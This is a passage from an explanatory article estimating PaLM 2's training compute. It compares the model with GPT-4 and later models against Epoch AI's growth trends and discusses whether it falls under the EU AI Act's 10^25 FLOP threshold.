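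PaLM 2's second place is less certain. It would have needed 2.9 times its estimated compute to match the estimate for GPT-4, and the most likely errors in the leaked figures would at most double PaLM 2's total. But GPT-4's total is also uncertain, with a 90% interval that starts at 8.2×10^24. The chance that PaLM 2 took more compute than GPT-4 is about 8% if PaLM 2's 90% interval runs from 2.5×10^24 to 1.5×10^25, and about 24% with Epoch's wider interval. Both figures assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. PaLM 2 would have ranked behind Minerva and GPT-3.5 only if its compute was barely higher than PaLM's.

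The ranking also leaves out models whose compute nobody has estimated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts about 70 notable models released in 2023, excluding versions built on an earlier model, and Epoch had compute figures for 44 of them. Epoch's table includes Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, but not the first Claude, which came out before PaLM 2. Epoch's researchers think the public usually knows about the largest models of any period, so a missing model is more likely to belong further down the list.

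PaLM 2 kept second place for six months, ahead of Claude 2, Falcon-180B and Amazon Titan, until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. Epoch estimated GPT-4 Turbo's training compute at 2.2×10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, so the figure is not very reliable. But PaLM 2 would have dropped a place anyway on 22 November, when the start-up Inflection AI reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. PaLM 2 fell out of the top ten in April 2024, and by September 2025 the table listed 30 models above it.

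### Comparison with the trend

Training compute has grown so quickly that a model's rank depends heavily on its release date. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for notable and frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. The researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the annual growth rate. They repeated this for several groups of models:

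| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |

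The growth rate for frontier models since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems for playing the board game Go. The researchers left them out because most of the systems' compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3 times a year. Leaving them out now looks right, because Epoch has since lowered its estimates for both systems from above 10^23 FLOP in its 2024 data to below 10^21 in a later table.

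Epoch checked the trend by extrapolating from OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The same calculation works for PaLM 2. GPT-3 took 3.1×10^23 FLOP and came out in May 2020, 2.95 years before PaLM 2:

- At 4 times a year: 3.1×10^23 × 4^2.95 ≈ 1.9×10^25 FLOP
- At 5 times a year: 3.1×10^23 × 5^2.95 ≈ 3.6×10^25 FLOP

PaLM 2's estimated compute is between a fifth and two fifths of these totals. The trend had reached 7.3×10^24 FLOP some 8 to 12 months before Google announced the model. GPT-4, by contrast, is within the trend's range for March 2023 of 1.5×10^25 to 2.8×10^25 FLOP.

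This shortfall isn't a good reason to doubt the leaked numbers. An extrapolation from GPT-3 starts with a record holder, so it predicts the compute of later record holders, and most frontier models use less. Even PaLM, which had the highest compute in Epoch's table when it came out, was below the line by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

Google's own growth was uneven:

- **PaLM to PaLM 2:** 2.9 times in 13 months, equivalent to 2.6 times a year.
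- **PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra:** 6.8 times in seven months, equivalent to 28 times a year.
- **PaLM to Gemini 1.0 Ultra:** 20 times in 20 months, equivalent to 6 times a year.

The last rate is close to the 5 times a year that Epoch found for Google DeepMind over the longer period, and it doesn't depend on the leak. But it relies on Epoch's estimate of 5.0×10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, which is based on benchmark scores and partial information about Google's hardware.

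Growth in compute would look steadier if PaLM 2 had taken twice as much as Epoch estimates, for example because Google trained it on two passes over the data. Compute would then have grown about 5-fold a year before PaLM 2 and 8-fold a year after it. This is only weak evidence for the higher figure, since companies don't increase compute at a steady rate from one model to the next. For example, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Pro on the same day as Gemini Ultra, and Epoch estimates that Pro took 1.8×10^24 FLOP, less than PaLM.

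### Models since PaLM 2

By 2024, developers were using similar amounts of compute to train much smaller models. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B each have about a fifth of PaLM 2's reported parameters, but their developers trained them on four to five times as many tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
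| PaLM 2 (leaked figures) | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 11 | 7.3×10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 7.9×10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 248 | 7.9×10^24 |

Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's 20, a ratio that doesn't account for the compute needed to run a model after training. At about 2 FLOP per parameter, running PaLM 2 takes 680 billion FLOP per token, compared with 140 billion for Llama 3 70B. A developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer.

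In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 68 times PaLM 2's compute. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew about fourfold a year. The rate from PaLM 2 to Grok 4 is higher, at sevenfold a year, because PaLM 2 used less compute than GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. In a separate summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would reach about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's compute.

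*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a larger estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a current model, "probably Mythos 5", which is an Anthropic model. That would be about 180 times PaLM 2's compute and 2.6 times Grok 4's. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* whether anyone would pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. If the essay is right, a developer has already done so, but Anthropic has not confirmed the number.

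A new flagship model doesn't always take more compute than the last one, so release dates aren't a reliable way to infer training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a case where OpenAI released a newer model with a smaller final training run.

Much of the record is uncertain because developers haven't disclosed how much compute they used. In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (April 2024), Rahman, Owen and You listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been above it but lacked confirmed training details. They urged developers to report their compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't estimate the compute of eight of them. It thought another 22 models were below that level but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

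Four of the eight models without a compute figure came from Google: Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3. The last Google language model with a figure in Epoch's September 2025 table is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, whose compute Epoch estimated from benchmark scores. PaLM 2 is better documented than the larger Google models that replaced it because its parameter and token counts have been reported, although both numbers come from a leak.

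### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such models as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

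PaLM 2's true training compute would have to be 36% higher than Epoch's estimate to reach the threshold, which is well within the range of possible error. Two passes over the training data would put it above the threshold, and it might also be above if the leaked figure of 3.6 trillion counts words instead of tokens. The leak therefore doesn't establish whether PaLM 2 is above or below the threshold, although it is probably below.

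Google would find this much easier to work out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate compute from either their hardware or the model's design, and give the 6ND rule as an approximation for large dense models. Developers must believe their estimate is accurate to within 30% and must document their assumptions. A 30% margin around 7.3×10^24 FLOP gives a range of 5.1×10^24 to 9.5×10^24, which is entirely below the threshold.

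However, the Commission counts more than the main training run. Developers must include fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses, and the compute used to generate any private synthetic training data, even data they later discard. They can leave out failed experiments, safety testing and calculations that the software repeats to save memory. The Commission also treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so Google's work on the medical and cybersecurity versions of PaLM 2 might count towards the total.

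These additions would have to be very large to change the result. If the leaked numbers are right, PaLM 2 was 2.7×10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. To reach it, Google would have needed to train the model on another 1.3 trillion tokens, more than the 780 billion it used to train PaLM.

A developer that expects to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and report its compute to two significant figures. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. By 2025 Google could have made a strong case for this about PaLM 2, whatever its exact compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

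These duties came too late to affect PaLM 2's release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the EU market into compliance. Google introduced Gemini as PaLM 2's successor in December 2023, and it would need to meet the 2027 deadline only for versions of PaLM 2 it still offered once the duties took effect.

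Compliance wouldn't necessarily make PaLM 2's compute public either. The model easily passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold that is the Commission's main test for a general-purpose model, and developers of such models must keep technical documentation that covers their computational resources. But they have to give it to the EU's AI Office only on request, and the Commission must protect trade secrets.

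When Google announced PaLM 2, GPT-4 was the only model in Epoch's table above 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. A September 2026 copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has that number.
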